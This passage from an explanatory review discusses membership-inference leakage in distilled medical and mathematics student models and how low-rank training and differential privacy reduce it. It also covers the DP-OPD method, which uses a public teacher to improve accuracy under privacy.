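Lu and colleagues tested two defences on the first student, which was the leakiest. The defences were low-rank training, which adjusts only small additions to the model, and low-rank training with differential privacy. The table gives the results for medicine. The gain in accuracy is the improvement over the untrained student's 49.0% on a separate set of 1,273 medical exam questions.

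| Training | Gain in accuracy | Attack AUROC | Identified at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.98 points | 0.967 | 74.0% |
| Low-rank | 2.46 points | 0.787 | 26.8% |
| Low-rank with differential privacy (ε of about 8) | 0.04 points | 0.504 | 2.3% |

Low-rank training kept about 62% of the gain but still left the student far from private. Adding differential privacy reduced the attack's success to chance, but the remaining gain was only about half a question out of 1,273. A student that learns almost nothing has little to leak, so this result does not show that private training can produce a useful medical student model.

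The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result suggests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an ε of 8 would allow an attacker to identify almost every training record. The evidence of protection is therefore that this attack and some weaker versions of it failed.

Differential privacy looked better in mathematics, where it kept 1.67 points of a 5-point gain and the attack scored 0.490. But the mathematics test had only 30 questions, with eight attempts at each, so 1.67 points is four more correct answers out of 240. The researchers tried only one privacy level in each subject, so a somewhat looser guarantee might have kept more of the medical gain.

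Training for less time may also reduce the leak. In a separate mathematics experiment, the attack's AUROC rose from 0.726 after 25 training steps to 0.877 after 100. When the teacher was a copy of the original student instead of a larger model, the AUROC rose from 0.594 to 0.699. Lu and colleagues do not report accuracy at these stages, so it is unclear how much stopping early would reduce it.

### Can a teacher make private training more accurate?

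*DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy distillation to recover some of the accuracy lost to differential privacy. The teacher is a public model that has never seen the private text. The student learns from the teacher's scores while DP-SGD limits the influence of each private record. Querying the teacher uses none of the privacy budget, because information from the private text can reach the finished model only through the student's updates.

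The tests used business reviews and patent abstracts, with an ε of 2. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point, so lower is better. The table compares the method with three other ways to train the same small student. The figures for those three come from an earlier study.

| Training method | Reviews | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD without a teacher | 48.12 | 41.80 |
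| DP-SGD for both teacher and student | 46.16 | 41.20 |
| Distillation with private synthetic text | 44.15 | 32.43 |
| On-policy distillation with a public teacher | 41.68 | 30.63 |

The new method reduced perplexity by 13% on reviews and 27% on patents compared with private training without a teacher. Khadem and colleagues give no result for a student without differential privacy, so we cannot calculate what share of the loss the method recovered.

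The advantage over synthetic text is less certain. In a test of five settings on the patents, perplexity ranged from 30.63 to 34.31, and only the best setting beat the 32.43 from synthetic text. All five did much better than private training without a teacher.

The method has not solved the problem in Lu and colleagues' medical test, where the private student had a teacher's help but gained almost nothing. Khadem and colleagues used no medical data and ran no attacks. They also treated each text's labels, such as a review's star rating, as public. On a clinical note, the label might be a diagnosis, which would need its own protection.

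The guarantee covers only the records used to train the student. If a hospital's teacher had been trained on its patients' records, adding noise while training the student would not give those patients a formal guarantee. The hospital would have to protect them separately, for example by training the teacher with differential privacy too.
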